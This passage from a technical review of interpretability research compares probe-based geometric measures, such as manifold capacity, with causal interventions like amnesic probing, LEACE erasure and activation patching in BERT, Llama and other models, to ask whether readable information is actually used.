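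Editing the written text instead tests whether later steps depend on the value the model wrote. In *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to solve multiplication and grid problems in steps, then replaced one intermediate number with a random one. The later steps and the final answer often changed to match. Many of the cases where they did not came from shortcuts, for example when the model multiplied a number by 1 and copied it without using the changed value.

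Chun and colleagues also take the timing of the peaks as evidence that written reasoning is real computation rather than a story added to an answer the model already has. The timing does suggest that the model works out each value close to where it writes it, but not whether that value then affects the final answer. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) tests this by making small changes to the numbers in a reasoning step and measuring the effect on the model's final prediction. It classes steps with little effect as "decorative".

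In the logic puzzles, one could make a similar edit by changing node 5's written result from "True" to "False" and check whether the activations at its parent change to match. Testing necessity would require changing the activations and leaving the text alone, which the shared directions for left and right children make practical. One could remove the left-child direction at every parent's position and count how often the model gets the parent's value wrong. Removing random directions of the same size would serve as a control.

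## Does removing part-of-speech or word information change what the model predicts?

A plane may separate BERT's part-of-speech clouds at some layer without BERT's later layers using that separation. They may use another direction, combine several directions nonlinearly, or not use part of speech at all. Mamou and colleagues never altered an activation and fed it back into the model, so their results don't show whether later layers use the separation. When other researchers removed part-of-speech information from BERT's activations, the model predicted fewer words correctly. The drop in accuracy was much smaller than the first such study suggested, and it wasn't largest at the layers where capacity is highest.

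### Separable is not the same as used

With five-example prompts, Llama 3.1 8B's category clouds were still easy to separate even when most of its answers were wrong. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found a mismatch between what probes could decode and what affected predictions in vision transformers that count the objects in an image. By the middle layers, a linear probe could read the count with over 90% accuracy from the CLS token, the vector on which the model bases its prediction. But replacing that vector with one from another image flipped the prediction only in the final layers. In the early layers, the prediction depended on the image patches that contained objects, although probes could barely read the count from them.

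A probe's direction can also differ from the one the model uses. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) found that ordinary least-squares probes decoded their target well, but editing activations along their directions did not have the expected effect on the output. Edits along the directions of ridge regression probes, which penalise large weights, largely did have that effect when the researchers chose the penalty by testing such edits. These probes pointed in directions of high variance. A random projection preserves differences along high-variance directions and obscures the rest, so capacity may be a better guide to what the model uses than the accuracy of an unregularised probe, but this is still a conjecture.

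High capacity isn't necessary for use either, as the earlier example of one useful axis among fifty noisy ones shows.

### Deleting a property or reshaping its clouds

A deletion test removes a property, such as part of speech, from the activations and measures how much the model's predictions worsen. A geometric test keeps the property but changes the radius or dimension of each class's cloud of activations, for example by doubling every vector's distance from its class centre. Only the geometric test gives direct evidence about capacity, because a perfect deletion makes the classes inseparable whatever their capacity was before.

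*LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess if and only if all the classes have the same mean. The mean of a cloud lies inside its convex hull, so a plane separating two clouds with the same mean would need that point on both sides. Making the class means equal therefore leaves clouds that no plane can separate, in any number of dimensions, whether the layer's capacity was 0.5 or 0.05 beforehand.

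An intervention can also move a cloud of activations without changing its shape. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) studied how a language model tracks the number of characters in a line, which it needs to break lines at the right place. The researchers took an activation, subtracted the average for its true character count, and added the average for a different count, so the activation kept its deviation from the average. Doing this in only six dimensions changed where the model broke the line. When they instead deleted the directions along which these averages varied most, the model's predictions got much worse only where the next token was a line break. Such specific damage is much stronger evidence that the model uses these directions to break lines than a general loss of accuracy would be.

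No one appears to have run a geometric test of this kind for part of speech. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* varied the radius and dimension of point clouds directly, but the clouds were synthetic and no model used them. Such a test would be hard to interpret on real activations, because pulling all nouns towards their common centre would raise capacity but also erase information about which noun each vector represents. That loss alone would make word prediction collapse.

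### Amnesic probing

The closest deletion test comes from Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*. They used the uncased version of BERT base (Mamou and colleagues used the cased one) and deleted labels with a method called iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the label from the activations.
2. Project every activation onto the space perpendicular to the classifier's weight vectors, so that the classifier gives every input the same scores.
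3. Train a new classifier on what is left, and project again.
4. Stop when a new classifier scores within one percentage point of always guessing the most common label.

Each round removes about one direction per label. For 12 coarse part-of-speech tags, the procedure ran for 22 rounds and removed 264 of the 768 directions. Losing that many could hurt any model, so as a control, Elazar and colleagues removed the same number of random directions. In a second control, they gave the correct label back as an extra input vector, retrained the output layer, and checked whether accuracy recovered.

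The table shows how often BERT's top-ranked word was correct, in percent, after deletion at the final layer. Intact BERT scored about 94% on visible words, which it only has to reproduce from its input, and about 57% on hidden words, which it has to infer.

| Deleted label | Directions removed (visible / hidden) | Visible: random directions | Visible: label deleted | Hidden: random directions | Hidden: label deleted |
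|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency relation | 738 / 820 | 12.3 | 7.1 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Fine part of speech (45 tags) | 585 / 675 | 56.5 | 12.3 | 24.7 | 6.0 |
| Coarse part of speech (12 tags) | 264 / 240 | 89.7 | 61.9 | 54.6 | 33.3 |
| Named entity | 133 / 95 | 92.6 | 83.1 | 56.9 | 48.4 |
| Start of phrase | 36 / 35 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 57.5 | 56.9 |
| End of phrase | 22 / 52 | 93.9 | 94.3 | 57.3 | 56.2 |

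The coarse part-of-speech tags give the clearest result. Deleting them lowered accuracy by 32 points on visible words and 24 on hidden ones, while random deletion lowered it by 4 and 2. Giving BERT the tags back fully restored accuracy. The hidden-word result for dependency relations is uninformative because the test deleted 820 directions, more than BERT has, so the targeted and random deletions both removed everything.

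Elazar and colleagues concluded that a label's probe accuracy is a poor indicator of its importance for prediction. Across the six labels, the rank correlation between the two was only about 0.09. But the raw accuracies aren't comparable, since always guessing the most common label scores 86% for named entities and 13% for fine tags. If we rank the labels by the probe's gain over that guess, the correlation with the damage on visible words rises to about 0.77. Neither correlation is strong evidence, though, because ranking the labels by the number of directions deleted gives the same order as ranking them by damage. The phrase boundaries are better evidence for their conclusion. Probes detected them with 83% to 85% accuracy, well above the 59% from guessing, but deleting them did not harm the prediction of visible words.

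### Which words BERT gets wrong

Deleting the coarse part-of-speech tags reduced BERT's accuracy on hidden words by 78 points for particles, 74 for conjunctions and 66 for determiners, but by only 12 for verbs and 9 for nouns. BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say". At 12,700 positions that held determiners, conjunctions or punctuation, it predicted a noun or a verb 3,982 times, up from 200 before the deletion.

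The closed classes are also the ones whose clouds change most in the capacity results for visible words, but the pattern has a simpler explanation. A few words such as "the" and "a" make up most determiners, so knowing that a hidden word is a determiner narrows it to a few likely words, while knowing that it is a noun leaves thousands of candidates. Deleting the tag therefore removes much of the information about which determiner is hidden, but little about which noun.

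A better eraser can't avoid this overlap. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) discusses SPLINCE, a newer eraser that removes a concept while preserving the covariance between the activations and a chosen task label. Here the task label would be the word. If a tag's words have no other tag, the tag's covariance with the activations is the sum of those words' covariances, so an eraser that preserved every word's covariance would preserve the tag's too. Part of speech is therefore an awkward property to delete, because BERT's task is to predict the words that define it.

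### Cleaner erasers, smaller effects

INLP removes far more than it needs to. LEACE uses the theorem about equal means to find the smallest change that makes a label linearly unpredictable:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the mean activation. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, P projects onto the directions that covary with the labels, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. In BERT, with 18 tags, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. INLP removed 360 over 20 rounds, and a classifier could still predict the tags better than by guessing. For each label, a simpler method called mean projection deletes the direction from the mean of all the other classes to the mean of that class.

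Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the BERT experiment with both methods. The table gives accuracy in percent. Intact BERT again scored 94.1 on visible words and 57.0 on hidden words.

| Deleted label | Mean projection | LEACE | Same number of random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency relation | 79.5 / 44.6 | 86.8 / 48.2 | 93.7 to 94.0 / 56.5 to 56.7 |
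| Fine part of speech | 65.4 / 34.2 | 71.0 / 37.6 | 93.9 to 94.0 / 56.6 to 56.7 |
| Coarse part of speech | 86.9 / 48.6 | 90.2 / 50.4 | 94.0 to 94.1 / 56.7 to 56.9 |

The new results still support the conclusion that BERT uses part of speech, but the effect is much smaller than first reported. Deleting fine tags with the new methods lowers accuracy on visible words by 23 to 29 points instead of 82, and deleting coarse tags lowers it by 4 to 7 points instead of 32. Most of the damage in the original experiment therefore came from the method used to delete the tags. Restoring the fine tags and retraining the output layer brought accuracy on visible words back to about 97% with either new method, compared with 92% after INLP.

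Dobrzeniecka and colleagues could not reproduce the original INLP result for fine tags. In their run, accuracy on visible words was 4.9% after deleting random directions and 14.6% after deleting the tags, so they say INLP can't establish a causal link here. But the control may be at fault. For hidden words, their INLP procedure applied 900 projections for fine tags but lowered the rank of the activations by only 440, because many of the directions overlapped. Nine hundred random directions don't overlap this way, so they remove all 768 dimensions. Accuracy under that control was 4.67%, the same as Elazar and colleagues got when they deleted everything.

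The control for the newer methods has the opposite weakness, because it matches the number of deleted directions but not how far the activations move. For fine tags, the hidden-word activations had an average cosine similarity with the originals of 0.97 after random deletion, 0.86 after LEACE and 0.78 after mean projection. Some of the damage from LEACE and mean projection could therefore come from moving the activations further. A fairer control would assign words to random groups of the same sizes as the tag groups and delete the directions that separate them.

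*LEACE* also tests decoder-only models by deleting part-of-speech information from the input to every layer in turn. The average surprise of the next token, measured in bits per byte of text, rose from 0.69 to 1.73 in LLaMA 7B and from 0.62 to 1.96 in LLaMA 30B, while random deletion changed it little or not at all. A model that uses only token frequencies would score 2.90, so the deletion removed about 47% of LLaMA 7B's advantage over that baseline and about 59% of LLaMA 30B's.

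These effects are large, but some of the damage may come from the models malfunctioning rather than from the missing information. After the deletion, Pythia 6.9B and 12B scored 3.57 and 3.20, worse than the 2.66 of a frequency-only model on their data. Losing grammatical information alone shouldn't make a model worse than one that ignores context entirely.

### Vectors that no sentence produces

Every word in a real sentence has a part of speech, so an activation without one would not have occurred in BERT's training. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) tested how much this matters by comparing deletion with counterfactual edits, which change a property's value instead of removing it. BERT chose between "lock" and "locks" in sentences where the subject was "the boy with the keys". Independent probes measured how completely an edit changed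 the subject's grammatical number and how well it preserved the number of the distracting noun, "keys".

In the final layer, INLP scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for selectivity. AlterRep, a counterfactual method that uses the same classifiers but moves the activation to the other side of their planes, scored 1.00 and 0.72. It also removed nearly all of BERT's 98.6% accuracy on the task. Canby and colleagues suggest that deletion methods such as INLP do badly because English has no subjects without grammatical number, and the probes that score the edits were not trained on any either. The low scores for deletion may therefore partly reflect how the edits are scored.

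Counterfactual edits can also move activations outside their natural range. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) gives the example of a class whose vectors fill a disc. Combining one coordinate from one member with the other coordinate from another can produce a vector up to 1.4 radii from the centre, outside the class. Turning a noun vector into a verb vector would still be a better test than deleting part of speech, because we can compare the result with real verbs.

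All these erasers also leave nonlinear information in place, which is harder to remove. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) found that its quadratic erasers backfired, while LEACE reliably made features harder to learn. If linear deletion damages predictions, that suggests the model uses linearly available tags, but a lack of damage doesn't show that it ignores part of speech, since it could still be using the nonlinear information.

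### Capacity and damage, layer by layer

Both BERT studies measured the effect of removing coarse part-of-speech information at each layer, so we can compare their results with the capacity trends. The comparison is approximate because the capacity study used 33 finer tags.

| | Part-of-speech capacity | Where deletion hurts most |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden words | rises with depth | around layer 3, and at layer 12 (INLP) |
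| Visible words | falls with depth | layer 11 (INLP in the original study, and LEACE) |

For hidden words, capacity is highest at layer 12, just before BERT predicts the word, and deleting the part-of-speech information there also does a lot of damage. At layer 3, capacity is still low and probes can't yet read the tags accurately, but deleting the little information available does lasting harm. After deletion at layer 2, probes on the later layers reached only 33% to 42% accuracy, compared with 32% from always guessing the most common tag. The later layers seem to build on a faint early signal that they can't recreate once it is gone.

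For visible words, the damage is greatest near the top of the network, where capacity is low, and later layers can repair early deletions. When Elazar and colleagues deleted the tags at one of the first seven layers, probes at later layers lost only 6 to 13 points, compared with 17 to 46 points for deletions further up. A small effect at layer 4 may therefore mean that BERT rebuilds the tag, not that it doesn't use it. The damage peaks at layer 11, in the stage where Voita and colleagues found that BERT-type models reconstruct the word's identity. Deleting a tag there interferes with copying the visible word to the output, which is different from using grammar to understand a sentence.

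The layer where the effect peaks isn't fully settled. In its own test of INLP, *LEACE* finds the greatest effect at layer 6, not 11, and attributes this to the hundreds of dimensions INLP removes. The LEACE method changed accuracy only mildly until layer 8, which makes layer 11 the more credible answer.

The size of the effects doesn't follow capacity either. Mamou and colleagues report that part-of-speech capacity is higher overall for visible words than for hidden ones. But deleting fine tags with LEACE made BERT lose about a quarter of its correct answers on visible words and a third on hidden words, and the proportional loss was also greater on hidden words for the other two labels. Guessing a hidden word depends more on its grammatical role than copying a visible one does.

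### Does the model still use the word itself?

Word capacity at visible positions falls steeply with depth, so later layers may stop using the word. Amnesic probing can't easily test this. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 tokens, and making all their mean vectors equal would generally delete all 768 of the model's dimensions, so researchers have swapped words instead.

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, asked Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Yi 6B for the capitals of 194 countries. At one layer, they replaced the vector for "Italy" in the question with the vector for "France" from another prompt. The swap changed the answer from "Rome" to "Paris" in roughly the lower two thirds of the network but had no effect in the top third, apparently because the models had already retrieved the necessary information from the country's position.

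They also replaced the vectors of all earlier tokens with random vectors of the same length. On the capitals task, this did no harm in about the top 30% of layers. On simple arithmetic with Llemma 7B, a model trained for mathematics, it was harmless only in the top 10%. The number of layers for which a word's vector remains useful therefore depends on the task.

This result and the fall in word capacity both suggest that a word matters less with depth, but the timing differs. In BERT the fall starts in the first layers, whereas the swap works until two thirds of the way up. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) offers a likely explanation. Feucht and colleagues trained probes on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B to identify the token at each position. Accuracy dropped sharply in the early layers for the last token of a multi-token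 word or name, such as "Wars" in "Star Wars", but not for most other tokens. They suggest that the model overwrites the token with a representation of the whole word or name.

If so, the token's identity can become hard to read from the vector even though the model still depends on that vector, because it now holds information about the thing the token refers to. The swap of "Italy" for "France" changes all of this information at once, so it can't isolate the effect of the word's identity. Swapping only the component of the vector that identifies the token would connect the swap results with the probe results.

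A decoder-only model uses a word's identity almost immediately at that word's own position. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) looked for the smallest set of weights that could predict the next token from the current one alone. In Pythia 1B, 0.17% of the weights outside the embeddings were enough to closely match word-pair statistics (correlation 0.96), and most of them were in the first layer's multilayer perceptron. Deleting these weights from the full model badly damaged its predictions and left it repeating a single common token, while deleting the same number of random weights from the same parts of the network had almost no effect.

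This agrees with capacity on one point, since word clouds are easiest to separate before the first layer, where these weights read the word. But capacity would not reflect much of what happens next. Chang and Bergen fitted linear maps from each layer of GPT-2 large back to the input embeddings and forward to the final layer. After the first layer, the typical rotation needed to get back to the input rose from 0 to 56 degrees, and the one needed to reach the output fell from 71 to 46. A pure rotation leaves capacity unchanged, so a model can turn its vectors from the current word towards the next word without changing how separable the words are.

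## Do interventions on in-context representations agree with the geometry?

Kirsanov et al. and Xiong et al. changed the prompt rather than the activations, so their results don't show whether better separation causes better answers. Several groups changed the activations in 2025 and 2026, but none reported manifold capacity, so their experiments give only indirect evidence about the geometric claims.

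### How activation patching works

Most of these experiments use activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another. A typical version uses a source prompt with solved examples and a target prompt with only a question:

1. Run the model on the source prompt and save the activation at one layer and one token.
2. Run the model on the target prompt. At the same layer, overwrite the activation of the chosen token with the saved one.
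3. Let the remaining layers run as usual and read the answer.

If the model now answers as though it had seen the examples, the copied activation contained information about them in a form that later layers can use. The usual score is the recovery rate:

recovery = (patched accuracy − target accuracy) / (source accuracy − target accuracy)

A rate of 0% means the patch did nothing, and 100% means it replaced the examples completely. Researchers can also patch only some directions of the target's activation and leave the rest in place.

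A failed patch is hard to interpret. The information may be spread over several tokens or layers, or the patch may come too late to affect other tokens. A successful patch can mislead too, because it may produce the right answer through a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use.

### Vectors that restore a task

Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, used patching to find where in a prompt a model holds a usable representation of its task. They gave Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters question-and-answer prompts for 14 simple tasks, such as finding antonyms or naming capitals. They copied the activation at the colon after the last "A", just before the answer, and pasted it over the same colon in a prompt without examples. The final question in the source prompt was a dummy, so the copied activation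 could not contain the answer to the question in the second prompt.

The vectors restored much of the models' accuracy. In 12 of the 14 tasks, vectors taken after more examples worked better and recovered a fairly constant share of the accuracy the models reached with the examples in context. The exceptions were two counting tasks, where the vectors recovered less than half that accuracy even after 32 examples.

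They repeated the procedure at the other tokens that all the prompts share, such as "Q" and the line break before "A". In most tasks, these patches restored almost nothing. Yet a linear classifier could identify the task, out of 14, almost perfectly from any of these tokens. Accuracy stayed high when they compared only tasks with a shared vocabulary.

This resembles Chun and colleagues' finding that, in written reasoning, probes could still read an old answer after its capacity had dropped. In both cases, information stays readable for a long time but takes a special form just before the model needs it. The resemblance supports distinguishing readable from usable information, but not the claim that capacity measures usability. To test that claim, one could compute the capacity of the 14 task clouds at each shared token and check whether it peaks at the colon before the answer.

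Part of the contrast between tokens may come from the method. Li and colleagues pasted each vector over the matching token, so later tokens had to retrieve the information from there. When they instead pasted the vector from the colon after "Q" over the colon before the answer, they partly restored the task. The earlier token therefore held some usable task information that patching the matching token did not reveal.

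Prompts that combined several subtasks gave a similar result. A vector taken from the colon before the answers restored the first subtask but usually not the later ones, whose representations formed at the commas before their answers. This fits the idea that the model prepares information only when needed. Chun and colleagues provide weaker evidence for this idea because they hid parts of the written reasoning and did not edit activations.

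The task vectors in Gemma 3 also became shorter and varied less as the number of examples grew, much as the class clouds in Xiong and colleagues' work became narrower. In some Qwen3 models they became longer and varied more, but the main patching results were the same. Tighter clouds are therefore not a general sign that a task representation works.

### Removing information the task does not need

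Kirsanov and colleagues found that in-context examples of one task lower the last-token capacity of other tasks' categories in the final layers. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanism of Task-oriented Information Removal in In-context Learning*, propose that this kind of loss helps the model. Given only "Donald Trump, label:", a model may answer "President" when the user wanted "Male". They propose that the model's activation contains information for many possible tasks, and that the examples remove most of it.

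To test this, they inserted a filter at the last token of prompts without examples. The filter's first matrix maps the activation to a few numbers, and its second maps those numbers to a new activation, so all other information in the original is lost. They trained the filter on labelled sentences and left the model's weights unchanged. They also stopped the last token from attending to earlier tokens in later layers, so that it could not recover the lost information.

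In Llama 3.2 1B, whose activations have 2,048 dimensions, a filter limited to two dimensions raised accuracy on film-review sentiment from near zero to a high level. But the filter does more than remove information. After training it to produce "positive" and "negative", the researchers switched the labels to "A" and "B" and retrained parts of it:

| Retrained part | Accuracy with the new labels |
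|---|---|
| Both matrices | 88% |
| Only the writing matrix | 84% |
| Only the reading matrix | 0% |

The writing matrix thus determines which words the model produces, which is the readout alignment that Kirsanov and colleagues thought was missing in their failed prompts. A two-dimensional filter like this is close to a small trained classifier attached to the model's output. Its success shows that the sentiment was already linearly readable without examples, as Yang and colleagues also found with their classifiers. Adding the filter's output to the intact activation, instead of replacing the activation, would test whether the rest of the activation had to be discarded, which this result doesn't show.

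Cho and colleagues then looked for the same process in ordinary prompts with examples. With enough examples, the share of the activations' variance along their main axis reached about 60% in the later layers, so the participation ratio of all the activations together was at most 2.8. The share of variance that passes through a trained filter also rose with the number of examples, roughly as accuracy did.

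Instructions clearly improved accuracy but barely changed either measure. Kirsanov and colleagues, however, found that an instruction raises last-token capacity. Variance measures may therefore miss a change that matters for separation, though the two studies also used different models and datasets.

For a causal test, Cho and colleagues switched off attention heads one at a time and identified those whose removal most reduced the share of variance passing through the filter. They then switched off all of these heads, which they called denoising heads, at once in prompts with eight examples. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over six classification datasets.

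| Model | Examples | All heads on | Denoising heads off | Random heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | randomly chosen | 71.0 | 55.0 | 67.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | none with the correct label | 14.5 | 1.1 | 10.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | randomly chosen | 77.6 | 72.1 | 76.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | none with the correct label | 21.7 | 7.5 | 18.9 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | randomly chosen | 74.0 | 68.4 | 74.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | none with the correct label | 23.5 | 11.6 | 26.8 |

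The loss is proportionally much larger when no example has the correct label. In ordinary prompts, other heads, called induction heads, can copy a suitable label from the examples. If the label is missing, they have nothing to copy, so the model depends more on the denoising heads.

The way the heads were selected weakens this evidence. The filter was trained to produce correct answers, so heads that feed into it are likely to matter for accuracy whether or not they remove anything. Random heads are therefore a weak control, and a better one would be heads that contribute as much to the answer but don't change the share of variance passing through the filter.

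The experiment matches the loss of capacity in both type and location, as both occur mainly in the later part of the network. A measurement of the irrelevant categories is still missing. If the denoising heads remove them, switching these heads off under a sentiment prompt should make the topics easier to separate again.

The account also seems limited to classification. When the task was to name a country's capital, no filter improved the model's performance. Each country has its own capital, so the model can't discard what distinguishes one country from another. A filter did help when the task was to name a person's profession, which many people share. All the tasks that Kirsanov and colleagues studied sort many texts into a few categories, so their results may not extend to tasks like naming capitals.

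### An answer that later layers overwrite

Kirsanov and colleagues found that accuracy on five-example prompts varied widely while capacity hardly changed, and concluded that the errors came from the readout. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) studied a more extreme failure, using prompts with eight examples, all labelled "cat", followed by a description of a dog. Six base models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters preferred "dog" to "cat" in at most 12% of cases, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were balanced.

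Liu used the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to the activations of intermediate layers, to find where the answer goes wrong. In Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, "dog" scored higher than "cat" nearly 100% of the time at layers 9 to 11, with both misleading and balanced examples. The figure fell to 0% by layer 14 with misleading examples and ended at 49% with balanced ones. Liu concludes that the model computes the right answer and then overrides it.

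The near-perfect score is weaker evidence for a correct intermediate answer than it appears, because all the scored items describe dogs. The result would be the same if the logit lens favoured "dog" at those layers regardless of the text. Showing that descriptions of cats produce "cat" at the same layers would rule this out.

The patching results don't depend on the logit lens. In Pythia 1B, Liu replaced the attention outputs at layers 7, 10 and 11 with those from a matching prompt that had correct labels. The probability of "dog" rose from 0.048 to 0.431, close to the matching prompt's 0.443, for a recovery of 98.4%. Of the 560 possible sets of three layers, only one recovered more, and the average set recovered 18%. The effect was more spread out in Llama 3.2 1B, where five layers together recovered 89% but no single layer recovered more than 6.7%.

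The misleading labels therefore take effect through attention well before the output layer. This is consistent with the readout account. The later layers might move both the dog and cat clouds to the "cat" side of the model's plane, which would leave capacity high, or merge the clouds, which would lower it. Liu measured only word probabilities, which can't distinguish these cases. A classifier trained on the last layer's activations under all-"cat" prompts could test whether the clouds remain separable.

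Another of Liu's experiments concerns the choice of output words more than the clouds. When the examples used five nonsense labels, such as "foo" and "vex", the models put 42% to 67% of their probability on those five words and less than 0.2% on "dog". The examples had determined which words could compete. Kirsanov and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it was the most probable in the entire vocabulary, so the same effect could have lowered accuracy in their experiments without changing capacity.

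Results from fine-tuning fit less well with the idea that failures lie mainly in the readout. *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* reports that models do better on tasks they encode more distinctly, and that fine-tuning earlier layers could improve both encoding and accuracy more than fine-tuning later ones. If misaligned readouts were the main problem, we would expect fine-tuning the later layers to help more.

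### Patching a small subspace

If examples help by flattening the clouds, a few directions should account for most of their effect. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, tested how many are needed. They gave Llama 3 8B prompts with 12 examples of a relation, such as country to capital, for 34 relations. They also used corrupted prompts that broke the relation, for instance by shuffling the answers. At layer 30 of 32, they found the directions in which the activations varied most strongly with the correct answers. About 73 directions, in a space of 4,096 dimensions, captured 98% of this covariation.

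| Patched part of the activation | Accuracy | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.0% | 0% |
| 73 chosen dimensions | 60.5% | 78.8% |
| The other 4,023 dimensions | 40.0% | 0% |
| The whole activation | 65.5% | 98.1% |
| Nothing, but with intact examples | 66.0% | 100% |

In another test, they swapped activations between two relations that applied to the same entity. Swapping the chosen dimensions made the model give the other relation's answer in 58.8% of cases. Swapping a random subspace of the same size did so in 2.3% of cases, and swapping a subspace from unrelated relations did so in 3.3%, both close to the 2.5% without any swap.

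These effects are large and specific. Patching the other 4,023 dimensions had no effect, which also makes it less likely that the subspace patch opened a route the model doesn't normally use. If the model's usual route ran mostly outside the chosen subspace, patching those dimensions should have restored some accuracy.

This result is only loosely related to the geometric claim, though. The directions were chosen using the answers, at a layer close to the output, so the patch may carry the answer rather than the task. The figure of 73 dimensions for 34 relations also describes the whole set of activations, whereas capacity depends on the number of dimensions each class cloud occupies.

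### Training a model towards a geometry

Patching copies activations that the model has already produced. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) instead changes the geometry through training. In its task, the model is given one of four nonsense words, such as "baf", and must answer "left" or "right". Two hidden rules assign opposite answers to every word, and the active rule changes without warning. After one error, a model that has learned this structure can reverse its answers for the other three words as well, while a model that has only memorised word-answer pairs has to relearn each word.

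They counted a session as showing inference if the model got the next new word after such an error right significantly more often than chance. They tested 11 base models from the Llama and Qwen2.5 families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

Their geometric measures were the parallelism score and cross-condition generalisation, not capacity. The parallelism score measures whether the direction from one rule to the other is the same in different conditions, for example for "left" and "right" answers. Cross-condition generalisation measures how well a linear classifier trained to identify the rule in some conditions identifies it in others. Both were higher in sessions that showed inference, mostly in the upper layers.

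The researchers then trained the models with a loss that only rewarded parallel directions for the rule, the answer and the reward. They did not train the models to predict any text. The share of sessions showing inference rose from 16.2% to 43.2%, and accuracy on the first new word after an error rose from 45% to 63%. The gain in accuracy depended on which layers the loss targeted:

| Layers trained for parallel directions | Gain in accuracy |
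|---|---|
| Lower | 4.8 points (not significant) |
| Middle | 16.6 points |
| Higher | 20.6 points |
| All | 17.8 points |

This is the most direct evidence that changing a language model's geometry can change its behaviour. The weak effect in the lower layers shows that not all training of this kind helps. However, the loss groups activations by the correct rule and the correct answer, so it gives the model information about the task as well as a target geometry. Repeating the training with shuffled groups would separate these two effects. Ordinary training on sequences from the task raised the share to 76.1% and also made the directions more parallel, although its loss did not explicitly reward this.

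The result also can't replace a test of capacity, because parallel directions can lower capacity. If the rule, the answer and the reward each have one fixed direction, the average activations for the eight conditions form the corners of a box. A plane can separate the plus corners from the minus corners in only 104 of the 256 ways of labelling them, however many dimensions the model has. That is fewer than half, so the critical dimension for random dichotomies would not exist. One plane still separates the two rules in all conditions, so a useful arrangement can have a low capacity, as with related part-of-speech tags that lie close together.

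The link between geometry and behavior can also depend on the task. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* reports that the straightening of activation paths tracked prediction when the model learned a grid of words, with a correlation of 0.87 over five context lengths, but did not track accuracy in tasks with solved examples.

### Capacity as a training objective

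In vision, researchers have trained a network to raise a form of capacity. Yerxa, Kuang and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Coding of Natural Images using Maximum Manifold Capacity Representations*, first had to simplify the measure, because the search for anchor points is slow and gives no gradient to train on. They assumed that each cloud is an ellipsoid. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are its standard deviations along its axes, then

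R = √(Σλᵢ²), D = (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², and so R√D = Σλᵢ

For weakly correlated centres, capacity depends mainly on R√D, which here is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values.

Each cloud consists of the network's outputs for randomly altered copies of one image, scaled to length 1. The method shrinks the clouds only indirectly, by maximising the nuclear norm of a matrix C that contains their centres. With two images, the norm is 2 if the copies of each image coincide and the two centres are at right angles, 1.41 if both images land on the same point, and 1 if the centres are at right angles but the copies disagree so much that each centre has a length of only 0.5. Maximising the norm therefore pulls copies of one image together and pushes different images apart.

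Yerxa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 this way on ImageNet, without labels, and then fitted a linear classifier to its frozen outputs. The classifier was 69.5% accurate with two copies per image and 72.1% with eight. With the same length of training, the established methods SimCLR and SwAV reached 66.5% and 72.1%. An objective derived from capacity can thus produce representations about as useful as those of the best competing methods.

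No one appears to have trained or steered a language model to raise manifold capacity. The nearest work on text is *Compressing Sentence Representation with maximum Coding Rate Reduction* (2023), which used a different measure of compactness to make sentence embeddings smaller with comparable scores on standard benchmarks. One obstacle is the choice of categories, because two altered copies of a photograph belong together, but two sentences can share a sentiment and differ in topic. Compressing the cloud of representations for each next token would also remove context that the model needs, as Abrahao's work on the spread of these clouds implies.

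A limited version seems feasible with the five sentiments that Kirsanov and colleagues used. One could train a small adapter to maximise the nuclear norm of the sentiment centres at the last token, while keeping the output layer fixed. Capacity and accuracy should both rise if separation limits accuracy, but only capacity should rise if alignment is the limit.

| Geometric claim | Intervention | Do they agree? | Not tested |
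|---|---|---|---|
| Information becomes easy to separate just before the model needs it (Chun and colleagues) | Copying task vectors between prompts (Li and colleagues) | Yes, in their timing | Capacity at the tokens where copying works or fails |
| Examples of one task make other tasks' categories harder to separate in late layers (Kirsanov and colleagues) | Filtering activations and switching off denoising heads (Cho and colleagues) | Broadly, for classification | Whether the other categories separate again with the heads off |
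| With few examples, wrong answers come from the readout, not from poor separation (Kirsanov and colleagues) | Replacing attention outputs under one-sided labels (Liu) | Unclear, since the error starts before the output layer | Whether the last layer still separates the classes |
| Examples help by lowering the clouds' dimension (Kirsanov and colleagues) | Patching 73 of 4,096 dimensions (Tang and colleagues) | Partly, since a few directions carry most of the effect | The dimension of each class cloud |
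| Accuracy rises as the geometry improves (Xiong and colleagues) | Training for parallel directions (Zeng and Wang) | Yes, on one task and with a different measure | Capacity, and the same training with shuffled groups |
| Raising capacity improves performance | Maximising a form of capacity in an image network (Yerxa and colleagues) | Yes, in vision | Any language model |
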